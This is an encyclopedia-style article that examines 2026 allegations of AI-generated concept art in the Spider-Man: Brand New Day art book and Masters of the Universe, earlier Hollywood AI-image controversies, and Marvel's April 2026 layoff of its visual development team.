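# The AI art disputes over Spider-Man: Brand New Day and Masters of the Universe

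## The two films, their concept art and the art book

In August 2026, disputes arose over AI in the concept art of two Hollywood films. Concept art is the pictures that artists make before and during production to work out how a film's characters, costumes and places should look. The first dispute was over *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. Readers of its official art book, which collects the film's concept art for the public, alleged that a New York street scene called "Big City, Little Spider" came from generative AI, software trained on many existing works that produces new images or text on request. The book credits the picture to the concept artist Scott McInnes. Nobody has established that McInnes used AI, and Comic Basics' *Spider-Man* (2026) reported a reply that attributed the picture's odd details to older photo-editing methods. Days later, attention moved to *Masters of the Universe*.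 Chromatic Studio, a design studio that had worked on the film, answered questions about its costume sketches by confirming that it uses AI as a tool, as Foley (2026) reported in *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy*. This general statement does not establish how much of any one sketch the software produced.

### The films

Sony's Columbia Pictures and Marvel Studios co-produced *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*, which Destin Daniel Cretton directed. Sony released it in the United States on July 31, 2026. Tom Holland plays Peter Parker, whom the world has forgotten and who now fights crime in New York full time. The film cost about $225 million and took in about $2.5 billion, more than any other film of the year.

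*Spider-Man: Brand New Day* is set in New York, but the crew filmed largely in Glasgow and at Pinewood Studios in England, where it built roughly three city blocks, according to AIPT's review of the art book, *The Art of Spider-Man*. The designers chose neighborhoods near the Queensboro Bridge and gave most of their attention to rooftops. Pictures of the city therefore had a practical use, because someone had to decide what a New York made of Scottish streets and studio sets should look like.

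Amazon MGM Studios released *Masters of the Universe* in the United States on June 5, 2026. It adapts Mattel's toy line, which most people know through the He-Man cartoons of the 1980s. In the film, a prince returns from Earth to free the planet Eternia from Skeletor, a skull-faced tyrant. The director, Travis Knight, came from stop-motion animation and drew storyboards (panels that lay out the action of a scene) for the entire film. It cost between $170 million and $200 million and earned about $114 million. Digital effects appear in 2,181 of its shots, and VFX Voice's *Embracing the Colorful Fun of Masters of the Universe* (2026) names six outside companies that worked on the effects. Chromatic Studio, which is not among the six, contributed to the costumes.

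### How concept art gets made

David Nakabayashi runs the art department at Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company that George Lucas set up for *Star Wars*. He told Stobie (2025), in *ILM Evolutions*, that concept art shows a crew the film it is going to make "when absolutely nobody has any idea what it will look like". His model is Ralph McQuarrie, whose paintings guided the look of the first *Star Wars* film. Concept art also helps with planning. ILM's model shop used to go through it, together with the storyboards, to see what work was coming, and producers budgeted on that basis.

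A concept artist starts with a brief, which can be a script or only the filmmaker's own account of the idea, according to *Concept artist (VFX)*, a career guide from the British training body ScreenSkills. The artist does some research, assembles mood boards of reference images, and then draws many versions. Some studios deliberately keep the first brief short. Daniel Matthews of the effects company Trixter told Failes (2022), in *How Internal Art Departments Help to Shape the VFX Story*, that a minimal brief gives artists room to get their bad ideas out of the way early.

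In *Inside the ILM Art Department* (ILM, 2026), Bimpe Alliu, a concept artist in ILM's London studio, describes making a picture of the landscape around Snake Mountain, Skeletor's lair in *Masters of the Universe*. Another artist had already designed the mountain, with its giant snake's head and body, so Alliu's brief covered only the land around it. Knight had a real location in mind, and Alliu and the visual effects supervisor Pietro Ponti looked for ways to make it more dangerous. Alliu produced about five to eight explorations, focusing on the size and shape of the mountains and on the lava pools. Scale was the main difficulty, especially for the lava. The peaks draw partly on Iceland and partly on the old cartoon, and Alliu shaped them to lead the viewer's eye to Snake Mountain.

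Marvel Studios uses the name "visual development" for both the stage in which artists make concept art and the department they work in. The artists sometimes begin before a script exists, and they may produce as many as 300 variations on a character before anyone approves a look, according to Laughing Place's *LightBox Expo Recap*, a report on a panel by the department.

The same artists paint keyframes, which are detailed pictures of important moments in the story. A keyframe typically takes an artist about two weeks. Marvel's artists often paint them as early exploration, before there is a script to illustrate, although in an orderly production keyframes would follow the approved designs. Effects teams later use them as a reference for the finished shots. Andy Park, one of the department's supervisors, said in QAGOMA's *Andy Park talks to us about his creative role at Marvel* that he deals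 directly with the director, the costume designer, the production designer and the visual effects supervisor. They turn the pictures into clothes, sets and digital models.

Much of a painting's value to a production is that it can be thrown away with little work lost. Leandre Lagrange, who headed the art department at Technicolor Creative Studios, explained to Failes that his artists paint the look of a complex effect first because simulating one is slow, and simulation artists would have to guess without a picture. Designs also keep changing after the hand-over. On *Masters of the Universe*, the production designer, Guy Hendrix Dyas, and his team built a digital version of most of the city of Eternos and its bridge. They shared it with Proof, a company that makes rough animated previews of scenes, and the effects company DNEG then spent months refining it. After everyone had agreed on the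 size of the bridge, Knight decided that it had to be much longer, and the effects team added another 250 meters.

Filmmakers use concept art mostly to make decisions. Cody Gramstad, an art director at ILM's Sydney studio, told Stobie that a concept artist's job is less to create artwork than to clarify and communicate ideas. By that standard, a street scene succeeds if it shows the director what the street should feel like, even if a fire escape in the corner makes no sense. The standard has limits, because concept art sometimes reaches the screen. Lagrange recalled that some concept pieces for *Prometheus* (2012), by an artist trained in painting film backgrounds, ended up in the final shots.

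### Who makes it, and who used to see it

Ryan Meinerding, head of visual development at Marvel Studios, said in Looper's *Head Of Visual Development Ryan Meinerding Dishes On The MCU's Path* that at many other studios someone in his position would work under a costume designer or a production designer. He said his team instead belongs to Marvel Studios and has stayed with the characters since *Iron Man* (2008). Gameliner's *Bevat Spider-Man*, a Dutch report on the art book, says the department uses freelancers as well as staff.

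Concept artists usually work freelance, according to ScreenSkills. They may work in a film's art department, in its costume department or for an effects company. Jobs vary widely in length. Alliu has had some that lasted a day, and spent two years on *The Marvels* (2023). Jelmer Boskma of Scanline VFX told Failes that productions often bring in his company partway through, because the director has changed their mind or the film's own art department has run out of time.

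One design can therefore pass through several companies. For Beast Man, one of Skeletor's henchmen, the production gave ILM an existing design and asked it to keep certain features and work out the rest. Pedro Manuel Blanco Villar, the ILM artist on the character, studied how gorillas carry their weight and how big cats' fur clumps, then revised the design with the client until they had a version an animator could use. Someone who later collects such pictures for a book may not know first-hand how each one was made.

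Individual artists also move between productions. The Direct's *Spider-Man* lists *Masters of the Universe* among McInnes's earlier credits, along with *Andor*, *Barbie* and *Wonka*. That credit does not connect him with Chromatic Studio's costume sketches, and the claim that he used AI on the Spider-Man picture is still an allegation.

For a long time, hardly anyone outside a production saw its concept art. Most of the pictures showed ideas the director had rejected, and the crew no longer needed any of them once it had built the final design. Foley writes that concept art now appears in artists' portfolios, promotional videos and art books. ILM's account of Snake Mountain, for example, is publicity built around two pictures and the people who made them. Artists also publish rejected work. *Masters Of The Universe Concept Art Reveals Unused, Darker Designs* (2026) reported that Constantine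 Sekeris, who had worked on Knight's film, posted designs on Instagram from earlier attempts to make a *Masters of the Universe* film. Strangers can now enlarge pictures made for a few colleagues and look at them for as long as they like.

### The art book as a product

An art book sells those working papers as art. Buyers want to see how the film might have looked. When GamesRadar+ recommended the Spider-Man volume on the day it went on sale, it attributed the genre's appeal to how drastically costumes and characters can change during production. Collectors also care about process. Parka Blogs' review of the book on the 2025 film *Superman* noted that it had only finished concepts and no character sketches, and considered the text about the production its main strength. Readers have also treated Marvel's series as a celebration of artists whose work seldom gets attention, according to Comic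 Basics, and that motive matters more here.

Someone who buys an art book has a reason to object to AI that a director in a hurry may not have. In *The Spider-Man AI scandal shouldn't be a surprise*, Fear quotes an X user who thought it should be illegal to sell an art book with AI pictures in it. The user assumed the allegation was true, but the comment shows that they thought buyers were paying for art made by people.

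The book's full title is *Spider-Man: Brand New Day – The Art of the Movie*. Jess Harrold wrote the text, Marvel published it, and the list price is $50. According to ComicBookMovie's *Spider-Man* (2026), that is half the price of the series' *Thunderbolts\** book and a third of the $150 Marvel charged for the one on *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*.

The art book's release date and length vary between listings. Comic Previews' *Spider-Man* (2026) and Organic Priced Books' *Spider-Man* (2026) give August 4 and 224 pages. Books-A-Million's *Spider-Man* (2026) gives August 18 and 208 pages, and Penguin's *Spider-Man* (2026), a New Zealand listing, gives September 2 and 208 pages. All four carry the same ISBN, so they describe a single edition. Comic Basics, writing on August 21, placed the release in that week, which fits August 18 and rules out the other two dates for the American edition.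 The 224-page count appears only with the August 4 date, which Marvel missed, so it probably comes from the first announcement and 208 is probably the final figure. Only a count of a printed copy would confirm this.

The book is a large hardcover with chapters on New York, the villains and the Hulk, and comments from the artists, the producers and Cretton. It leaves out Sadie Sink's character entirely, to protect a surprise in the film. AIPT praised the book but regretted that most of the art is polished digital renderings, with few rough sketches or thumbnails. That complaint has some bearing on the dispute, because a polished rendering, unlike a page of sketches, gives almost no sign of how it was made. The allegation covers very little of the book. GamesRadar+'s *Spider-Man*, a news report on the backlash, noted that no other picture in the book, and no part of the finished film, faced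 the same charge.

### The tools in question

Film concept art looks like photography today largely because directors asked for that. Nakabayashi dates the change to *Pirates of the Caribbean: The Curse of the Black Pearl* (2003). Its director, Gore Verbinski, did not want pencil sketches and asked to see how the cursed pirates would look in the film. The ILM artist Aaron McBride photographed beef, turkey and salmon jerky, decided that the turkey looked most like dried muscle, and laid scans of it over a plastic skull. After that, Nakabayashi says, everything had to be photoreal.

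Photobashing, which means building a picture by cutting, joining and painting over photographs, became a routine way to meet that demand. Boskma mentions it to Failes alongside digital painting and sculpting. Artists do much of this work in Adobe Photoshop, and three of its tools matter to the argument over the Spider-Man picture. The clone stamp is a brush that copies pixels from one part of a picture to another. Content-aware fill closes a gap with matching pieces of the surrounding picture, while generative fill closes it with new content from an AI model.

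Only generative fill is generative AI in the sense the critics mean. Content-aware fill has been in Photoshop for years and works from the pixels already in the picture. Gameliner reports that this distinction came up early in the online argument. But an artist can use all three tools on the same picture, so knowing that someone made a street scene in Photoshop, or started it from photographs, does not show whether they used AI.

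## Earlier disputes over AI images in films, 2023 to mid-2026

Disputes over AI images in films were already three years old when the Spider-Man art book came out. Writing about the book, Fear listed three earlier cases as signs that the film industry had taken up AI: *The Brutalist*, a *Fantastic Four* poster and *Supergirl*. *The Brutalist* is the only one of the three where someone involved confirmed using AI for images. The clearest case is an older one, the opening titles of Marvel's *Secret Invasion*, because both the director and the company that made the titles spoke openly about using AI.

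### Secret Invasion, 2023

In June 2023, Ali Selim, the director of the Disney+ series *Secret Invasion*, told Polygon that AI had been used to make its opening titles. VentureBeat described them as showing city skylines, explosions and deformed figures that resemble the hero, Nick Fury. The series is about shape-shifting aliens, the Skrulls, who live unnoticed among humans, and Selim thought the technique suited a story about not knowing who anyone is. ScreenCrush reported that Selim denied choosing AI to cut costs or at the last minute. The production gave the AI vendors ideas, themes and words, and "then the computer would go off and do something", which the team could alter with further words. Selim also admitted to not really understanding how the software worked, according to Winter Is Coming (2023).

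Method Studios, the effects company behind the titles, answered the criticism in a statement to The Hollywood Reporter. It said the work went from storyboards to illustration, AI generation, 2D and 3D animation, and finally compositing, in which artists combine the separate layers into one picture. TechSpot (2023) reported that the AI tools, some of them custom-built, had produced the characters' attributes and movements. Method said people did the rest by conventional means. In response to fears of layoffs, it said, "No artists' jobs were replaced by incorporating these new tools". TVLine's *Secret Invasion's Opening Credits, Created With AI, Cost 'No Artists' Jobs'* printed the statement at length.

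The assurance about jobs is hard to check. Method could have kept every employee and still hired fewer people than a sequence made without AI would have needed. Gizmodo Australia (2023) noted that the show's end credits list a handful of producers, an art director, one animator, an AI director, a VFX director and a concept credit for the titles. That looks like a small team, but judging how small would require the credits of a comparable sequence. Method's assurance also covered only its own work on one sequence, not the layoffs in Marvel's visual development team in April 2026.

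Critics included Jeff Simpson, a concept artist who said he had spent almost half a year on the series. He wrote on Twitter that he was "devastated" and called AI "unethical, dangerous and designed solely to eliminate artists careers". The dispute was sharper because Hollywood's writers were on strike that summer and wanted protection against AI in their contract.

Another objection concerned the software's training data. GamesRadar+'s *AI art, Stan Lee, and Marvel's complicated history with properly crediting artists* pointed out that Method had not mentioned training data, and that image generators are trained on millions of pictures, mostly without the artists' permission. A company could in principle train a custom tool on its own artwork, but Method said it had also used existing tools, so the objection probably applies to at least part of the sequence.

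### The Brutalist, early 2025

Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist* follows a fictional Hungarian architect, played by Adrien Brody, who starts again in America. In a January 2025 interview with the technology site Red Shark News, the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, discussed the production's use of Respeecher, a program that alters recorded speech, to correct sounds in the actors' Hungarian dialogue. Red Shark also wrote that the filmmakers had used AI to "conjure" architectural drawings and finished buildings in the architect's style, a description that Dwell's *Why People Are Freaked Out That “The Brutalist” Used AI for Architecture* quoted. The article placed these designs in the film's closing sequence.

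The part about buildings was Red Shark's summary. Jancsó's comments on record are vaguer. He said the filmmakers used AI for "tiny little details that we didn't have the money or the time to shoot", and that other methods could have done the same work more slowly. A widely shared complaint on X on January 19 accused the film of using AI to avoid paying visual artists, according to Creative Bloq's *The Brutalist’s AI controversy sparks heated ethical debate* (2025). Nerdbot (2025) reported that others wanted the Academy to disqualify the film from the Oscars.

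Corbet replied through the distributor, A24, in a statement that TheWrap obtained. He said that neither the production designer, Judy Becker, nor anyone on her team had used AI "to create or render" the buildings, and that "all images were hand-drawn by artists." He also said that for a memorial video in the background of one shot, the editorial team had made "pictures intentionally designed to look like poor digital renderings circa 1980".

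However, Becker had said in a 2022 interview with Filmmaker Magazine that the film's architecture consultant, Griffin Frazen, had used Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions, to make three Brutalist buildings "quite quickly". An illustrator would then redraw them. Futurism drew attention to the interview, as did PC Gamer in *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI*, and Red Shark cited it in an update to its article. PC Gamer concluded that AI had helped with early ideas, and that no AI image had gone into the film unaltered.

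That is a fair reading of the drawings. Corbet's denial and Becker's account can both be true if "create" means making the finished picture and Frazen does not count as part of Becker's team. But a reader who saw only the denial would not have guessed that Midjourney was involved. The memorial video is less clear, because the editors made it and Corbet's denial covers Becker's team. Corbet did not say what software the editors had used, though one of them, Jancsó, had been the first to talk about AI.

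The controversy did not sink the film. It received ten Oscar nominations and won three, including best actor for Brody.

### The Fantastic Four poster, February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Marvel released the first trailer for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* and four posters. In one poster, which shows a crowd waving blue flags, viewers noticed that a man holding a flag and a woman with a camera each seemed to be missing a finger. Two women had the same face, and some limbs looked the wrong size. One user thought a girl's legs resembled wheels. Posts on X and Bluesky accused Marvel of using AI instead of hiring artists, according to TheWrap's *Marvel Denies Using AI in ‘Fantastic Four’ Poster Following Social Media Backlash*.

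Marvel denied using AI the same day, first to TheWrap and then to other outlets. It told IndieWire that "AI was not used in the creation of these posters", but The Daily Dot (2025) noted that the spokesperson did not explain the flaws. Many users did not believe the denial. PetaPixel's *Disney and Marvel Deny Using AI in ‘Fantastic Four’ Movie Poster* (2025) said Marvel's silence about its process had left room for conspiracy theories, and guessed that the poster probably combined generative AI with Photoshop.

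There were ordinary explanations for most of the flaws. Copying figures to fill out a crowd is an old photo-editing trick, and Boing Boing (2025) said repeated faces are not a sign of AI, though it still thought AI had generated some elements of the poster. The missing finger is harder to explain. Kotaku's *Marvel Denies AI Used In Fantastic Four Movie Poster* suggested that it might be hidden behind the flagpole. Creative Bloq (2025) proposed that the man may originally have been pointing, until someone told the artist to put a flag in his hand. It also observed that viewers now blame AI for the kind of mistakes they used to call "Photoshop fails".

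The denial could still be wrong, because a spokesperson can only pass on what the studio knows, and Kotaku raised the possibility that one artist had used AI without telling anybody. But the accusation rested entirely on the flaws, which hurried photo editing explains about as well as AI does. Marvel's denial is the only direct testimony, though judging by Fear's list eighteen months later, it has had little effect on how people remember the case.

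### The Supergirl featurette, August 2026

On August 11, 2026, Warner Bros. uploaded a short behind-the-scenes video to YouTube about Jason Momoa's transformation into Lobo, a DC Comics alien who appears in *Supergirl*. In it, the director, Craig Gillespie, shows Momoa pictures of the character on a laptop. Viewers thought the pictures were AI-generated, and GamesRadar+'s *Supergirl faces generative AI backlash as deleted video seems to show use* reported that these viewers cited a distinctive blurry look. The blur is weak evidence because viewers saw the pictures only in footage of a laptop screen. Nobody has said who made the pictures.

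On August 13, two days after the video was uploaded, Wilding (2026) wrote in *Supergirl Comes Under Fire For AI Usage With Jason Momoa's Lobo Design* that Warner Bros. had just pulled it. The removal drew far more attention to the clip than the upload had. One viewer on X wanted a refund for their cinema ticket, and another asked why the filmmakers had not used the comics, in which Lobo has appeared since 1983.

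Press accounts disagree about whether anyone admitted to using AI. Wilding, relying only on the video, stated as fact that generative AI had made all the designs. Fear wrote of *Supergirl* "admitting to using AI" but cited no statement. GamesRadar+ said only that the mock-up looked like an AI-generated image.

GamesRadar+ was right to be cautious. The Direct's *DC Studios Removes Supergirl Movie Feature Following Backlash* treated the AI use as real, but it too found no official statement from DC Studios, Warner Bros. or Gillespie. Comics Beat also found no comment from anyone on the film, and acknowledged that the art might not be AI-generated. Fortress of Solitude's *We Asked Warner Bros. and Effects Company About Supergirl's AI Claims* reported that neither local Warner Bros. representatives nor Legacy Effects, a company that appears in the video, had replied by publication. No admission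 of AI use had come to light by early December 2026. Fear may have mistaken the confident early reports, or the video itself, for an admission.

Many viewers took the removal as an admission of guilt. *Warner Bros. Allegedly Pulls Supergirl Video After AI Backlash* quoted one commenter who wrote, "They'll hide everything at all costs." But a studio has good reason to withdraw a promotional video that is making people angry, whether or not they are right. The Direct also noticed that the same featurette was still among the extras on the film's digital release, which makes it less likely that the studio was trying to hide it.

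Earlier statements by DC's leaders made the matter more awkward. James Gunn, who co-heads DC Studios, rejected AI in filmmaking in 2023 and mocked fake AI pictures of Batman in 2025. Jim Lee, the head of DC Comics, promised in October 2025 that the publisher would never support AI-generated stories or artwork. Lee was speaking for the comics, so his promise did not strictly cover film directors, but fans did not make that distinction.

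### Where the images appeared, and who confirmed AI use

| Case | Where the image was | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| *Secret Invasion* titles | In the series itself | The director and Method Studios confirmed it |
| *The Brutalist* buildings | Behind the scenes, as a basis for drawings | The production designer confirmed it for early images; the director denied it for the finished ones |
| *Fantastic Four* poster | In advertising | Marvel denied it |
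| *Supergirl* mock-up | Behind the scenes, until a promotional video showed it | Nobody has confirmed or denied it |

Both confirmations came from people describing their own work to journalists. Becker talked about Midjourney more than two years before the row over *The Brutalist*, apparently without thinking the subject was sensitive. Nobody has confirmed AI use in the two cases that began with viewers studying a picture. After the reaction to *Secret Invasion* and *The Brutalist*, a studio has little to gain from being as open as Selim or Becker, so its silence is poor evidence of whether it used AI.

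Whether an AI image appeared on screen affected the reaction less than one might expect. The *Secret Invasion* titles were part of what viewers had paid to watch. A director and an actor used the Lobo pictures only to discuss a costume, yet at least one viewer wanted a refund over them.

Viewers changed what they looked for. In 2023 people disliked the general strangeness of the *Secret Invasion* figures, and the director had already told them that AI was the cause. With the *Fantastic Four* poster they counted fingers and compared faces, a kind of inspection that has also led to false accusations against artists. By August 2026 they were examining backgrounds. On August 21 an X user who believed that the Spider-Man art book contained AI work told others to look at the traffic lights and fire escapes, in a post that Foley reproduced. A Reddit user, TheArtbookCollector, pointed to warped shapes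 in the buildings and taxis of the same picture. The subject explains some of the shift, because a street scene shows fewer hands than a crowd does. As with the poster, viewers reasoned that a detail that makes no sense must come from AI. The use of AI remains an allegation for both pictures.

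## Marvel lays off its visual development team, April 2026

On April 14, 2026, four months before the Spider-Man art book went on sale, Marvel Studios began laying off most of the staff artists whose work fills such books. The layoffs were part of a cut of about 1,000 jobs at its parent company, Disney. The better-supported causes are a shorter list of films and a preference for freelancers. Many fans concluded that AI was replacing the artists, but there is little evidence for that.

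### What the team did

Marvel assembled the team for *The Avengers* (2012), which put the heroes of five earlier films into one story. Winder (2019) writes in *Earth's Mightiest Artists*, a profile of four of the team's members, that the studio wanted an in-house group to steer a project of that size. One of the group's main duties, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney just laid off the team*, was to make characters from different films look right together.

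Kevin Feige, the president of Marvel Studios, also cared about the comics. According to Gizmodo's *Marvel Studios’ Former Art Staff Discuss ‘Shortsighted’ Layoffs*, a former member of the team told the entertainment site Polygon that it existed because Feige "had a particular vision of how things should be translated". When a character was new to the films, the team usually designed it first and then passed the design to the film's crew. Feige's artists were fans who wanted to keep the look of the original comics, which one of them said film people tend to avoid.

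The team's pictures shaped scenes as well as costumes. Rodney Fuentebella painted a keyframe for the elevator fight in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), expecting it to take place in a large freight elevator. When the filmmakers chose an ordinary one, he and Ryan Meinerding, the head of the department, spent a long time in a rickety elevator in Manhattan Beach working out how ten attackers could fit.

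The team's independence, unusual in Hollywood, annoyed some other departments. One former member told Polygon that the costume department was among those that "didn't like having us around".

The team had seven staff members in 2019 but sometimes grew to 30 artists with freelancers. Andy Park, who joined in 2010 and later became director of visual development, said the work had grown from one film a year to three. Marvel later expanded the department again for its Disney+ series. Michael Uwandi, a former Marvel artist, put its size at 13 to 15 people, according to Aimirul in *Marvel’s MCU art team layoffs have fans worried about what comes next*.

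### How many people lost their jobs

Disney's new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, announced the cuts in a memo to staff. Forbes, as quoted by ScreenCrush, reported that Marvel had let go nearly the entire visual development team and would keep only a skeleton crew of production staff to hire people for each project. According to Bleeding Cool, Deadline also described a small team that would hire outside contractors for each film. Those laid off included Park and the concept artist Wesley Burt, who wrote on X that the layoff meeting was in a conference room with Burt's own mural of Loki on the wall. Meinerding kept his job, according to We Are Resonate's *Marvel’s Visual Director Andy Park Laid Off After 16 Years* (2026).

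Popverse's *Marvel layoffs hit around 7% of staff, impacting movies, TV, and comics* (2026) gave a milder account. Its sources inside Marvel denied that the studio had reduced the department to a skeleton crew or planned to give all future design work to freelancers. But Marvel could dismiss most of the team, keep Meinerding and a few others, and still truthfully say that it was not outsourcing everything. According to The Beat (2026), Park, who had been there from the start, headed a farewell statement with the dates "2010–2026", as if the team had ended. The reports of deep cuts are probably right, but no one has been more specific about who stayed than "a handful".

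The percentages in the press are less reliable. Nellie Andreeva of Deadline wrote, "About 8% of the workforce has been let go, I hear", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Marvel Layoffs 2026* (2026). She meant Marvel's workforce, including its comics, legal and finance staff. Disney disputed this figure, telling TheWrap that the share was "much smaller" (*Disney’s 1,000-Person Layoffs Claim Entire PR Teams, Specialty Divisions*). Popverse put it at 7 to 8%, or fewer than 50 people. If so, Marvel employed at most about 700 people, and the visual development team, about 2% of them, accounted for perhaps a fifth of the layoffs.

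The sentence about "the workforce" does not name the company, and some reports soon applied the figure to the wrong group. In its first report, Kotaku (2026) correctly applied the 8% to Marvel's staff across many departments. A few weeks later, Kotaku wrote that the visual development team had reportedly lost nearly 10% of its own staff, and gave no source. That cannot be right, because Park and Burt alone come to 13% of a team of 15. Most likely, someone rounded up the figure for all of Marvel and applied it to the team. The A.V. Club's *Evangeline Lilly stings Disney for laying off Marvel's visual design team* made the opposite mistake and applied the 8% to all of Disney.

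### Why Marvel made the cuts

Disney attributed the layoffs to Marvel making fewer films and series, TheWrap reported. The company also cited savings from merging Marvel Entertainment, the older comics business, into Marvel Studios, and a general effort to control costs. The Beat's *Layoffs hit Marvel Entertainment and Marvel Studios* similarly described the staff as having become "over inflated" when Marvel was releasing four or five films and shows a year.

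A shorter schedule is a good reason to shrink the team but not to eliminate it. In 2019 seven staff artists, with freelance help, covered three films a year, so Marvel could have gone back to a team of about that size. Hiring nearly everyone by the project instead saves the studio from paying artists between films. The A.V. Club thought this the most plausible explanation, and one of the former members who spoke to Polygon expected Marvel to rehire the artists "on a freelance basis". Eastern Eye's *Marvel Studios loses core creative team as Disney announces 1,000 layoffs* (2026) also reported that some of them would return as contractors.

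Studio politics may have made the department easier to cut. But the evidence comes from people who had just lost their jobs, and none of them described how Marvel reached its decision. Their accounts show that other departments resented the team, but not whether anyone in those departments had a say in the layoffs.

The suspicion that AI played a part in the layoffs began with D'Amaro's statement in the memo that the pace of change required "a more agile and technologically-enabled workforce". Reid Southen, a concept artist, commented on X, "This feels like AI talk without them actually just saying it." Fans agreed, and one called the layoffs "literally what we feared". The Beat brought up the *Fantastic Four* poster. Marvel had denied the accusation about the poster a year earlier, but it still helped make the new one believable.

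However, the full memo, reproduced in Laughing Place's *I Know This Is Hard*, never mentions AI. It went to all of Disney, and D'Amaro introduced the cuts by discussing the company's new marketing organization, where Variety expected most of the job losses. TheWrap could not tell what the phrase meant, and it is almost worthless as evidence about a dozen concept artists in Burbank.

Uwandi, one of the former staff, told Polygon that it would be no surprise if AI were a motive for the layoffs. Another artist, who had worked for Marvel more recently, alleged that other departments at the studio, including costume and art designers, were using AI, though apparently visual development was not. The A.V. Club added that, according to one staffer, the crews of individual films already used AI to develop visuals but had put nothing generated into a final shot. If that is true, film crews had less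 need to ask Feige's team for early pictures, and AI could have contributed to the layoffs indirectly. But the artist was anonymous and named no film, and a third former member rejected AI as the explanation.

Forbes wrote that "it does not appear that these specific jobs were eliminated for reasons involving AI", a statement Kotaku quoted in its first report. Eastern Eye's sources said the same and pointed to the smaller schedule. Disney's explanation to TheWrap did not mention AI, so the explicit denials in these reports rely on unnamed sources.

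Disney's earlier record with AI also counts against the idea that AI replaced the team. TheWrap's *How Disney’s AI Ambitions Hit a Wall*, from November 2025, reported that the company had put $50 million into an AI program and then fired the executive in charge of using the technology in production. Resistance from actors and animators and the limits of the software had slowed the work. Disney was hardly ready to have AI design its superheroes five months later, though individual artists and film crews could still have used commercial AI tools on their own.

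### Evangeline Lilly and the OECD entry

The accusation reached a much larger audience on April 29, when Evangeline Lilly, who played the Wasp in the *Ant-Man* films, posted a video on Instagram. Lilly had asked Park, who designed the Wasp's costume, whether the reports were true. In the exchange that Kotaku quoted, Park confirmed only having been laid off. Lilly added the claim that the people who had designed the characters "are now being replaced by AI", which would take their designs and produce variations on them.

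The opinion soon appeared as fact in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry is titled *Disney Replaces Marvel Artists with AI, Leading to Mass Layoffs and Outcry*. Its summary, labeled "AI generated", states that Disney laid off about 8% of its workforce and replaced nearly the entire Marvel team with AI systems trained on the artists' earlier work. It cites Lilly's criticism as a reaction to these events.

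Disney had about 231,000 employees at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Hindustan Times' *Disney plans to cut thousands of jobs* (2026). Eight percent of that workforce would be more than 18,000 people, but the April cuts came to about 1,000, less than half of one percent.

Forbes reported the loss of nearly the entire team, but nobody in the April reporting identified an AI system that had taken over the team's work, let alone one trained on its pictures. The replacement claim probably comes from Lilly's video, and the entry presents the accusation as fact. The error also affects the classification, because the entry counts the case as an incident on the ground that the artists had already lost their jobs to AI. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view, but someone who finds the entry through a search may see only the title.

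### Whether the layoffs could have affected the Spider-Man picture

Marvel began the layoffs fifteen weeks before *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* opened on July 31. A picture made to help plan the film's New York sets must predate the layoffs, because the crew needed it before filming. But artists sometimes paint new concepts late in a production, for effects shots or reshoots, so only a date for "Big City, Little Spider" could completely rule out that it was made after the layoffs. The A.V. Club expected the effects of the cuts to take at least a few years to reach cinemas.

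The move to freelancers does not explain the picture either, because the department had already used them for years. Scott McInnes, whom the book credits, allegedly used AI, but this has not been confirmed. If he did, it was most likely while Marvel still had its full team.

It is harder to judge whether the layoffs affected the book. Marvel had to print it and get it into shops in the eighteen weeks between the first layoffs and August 18, the probable release date, so it had probably chosen most of the pictures by April or soon afterward. Losing experienced staff could have weakened the last round of checks, but Meinerding, who reportedly checked the pages, was among those who stayed.

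The layoffs changed how people looked at the book, a collection of Marvel's concept art. When buyers opened it, they knew Marvel had just dismissed most of its concept artists, and many already believed AI was the reason.

### Disney's cuts and its AI plans to December 2026

Disney's best-known AI project had collapsed shortly before the layoffs. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI said on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The companies never completed the deal and no money changed hands, sources told BusinessDay, though critics of the layoffs often cited the $1 billion as money Disney had spent on AI instead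 of artists.

Disney eliminated hundreds more positions in July, about 150 of them at Pixar, according to *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming* (Lang, 2026). In September it cut another 200 to 300 jobs in technology and human resources, but none at the film studio. In early November, Bloomberg reported that Disney was planning thousands more layoffs and had asked some managers to cut annual costs by 20%. Disney was cutting jobs even though its revenue had risen 7% and its operating income 21% in its fiscal third quarter.

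Academics who study the industry also doubted that AI explained these cuts. Miranda Banks, a professor of film and television at Loyola Marymount University, said in *What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs* (Cameron, 2026) that the cuts were "tied to shareholder expectations, not a sudden usefulness of AI technologies". Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School pointed out that a new chief executive is under particular pressure to show progress. Both were judging from outside, and Bloomberg and CNBC did include pressure to adopt AI among the reasons they gave.

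Meanwhile D'Amaro was making AI a higher priority. In September Disney named Karandeep Anand as its first chief technology officer, starting October 2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney names first-ever chief technology officer* (2026). Anand had run Character.AI, a chatbot company that Disney had accused a year earlier of copying its characters, including Peter Parker. His new job includes setting common standards for AI systems across Disney's businesses, which had each developed their own methods. Cheng (2026), in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*, reported on November 25 that longtime executives were reacting badly to this. One insider said Anand had "made a bunch of enemies."

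On November 9 Disney and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that they would build private AI models trained on Disney's own characters and artwork. Disney's theme-park designers already had one that turns a hand-drawn sketch into finished concept art. Kyle Laughlin, a Disney research executive, told CNA that work that once took months now takes hours or days (*Disney, Adobe to co-develop custom AI models tailored for media giant*). StudioLAB, an innovation group within Walt Disney Studios, will be the first to use the models for films, to explore concepts.

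This is much closer to what Lilly described than anything Disney was known to have in April, but it does not make the accusation true, because the film agreement came seven months after Marvel dismissed its artists. Laughlin said the tools were "in no way meant to replace" jobs at Imagineering, the theme-park design division, but that assurance does not cover the film studios. Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* (2026) described a different risk, that Disney could still employ concept artists but need fewer of them because each would work faster.

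## The Spider-Man art book: the allegation and the replies, August 2026

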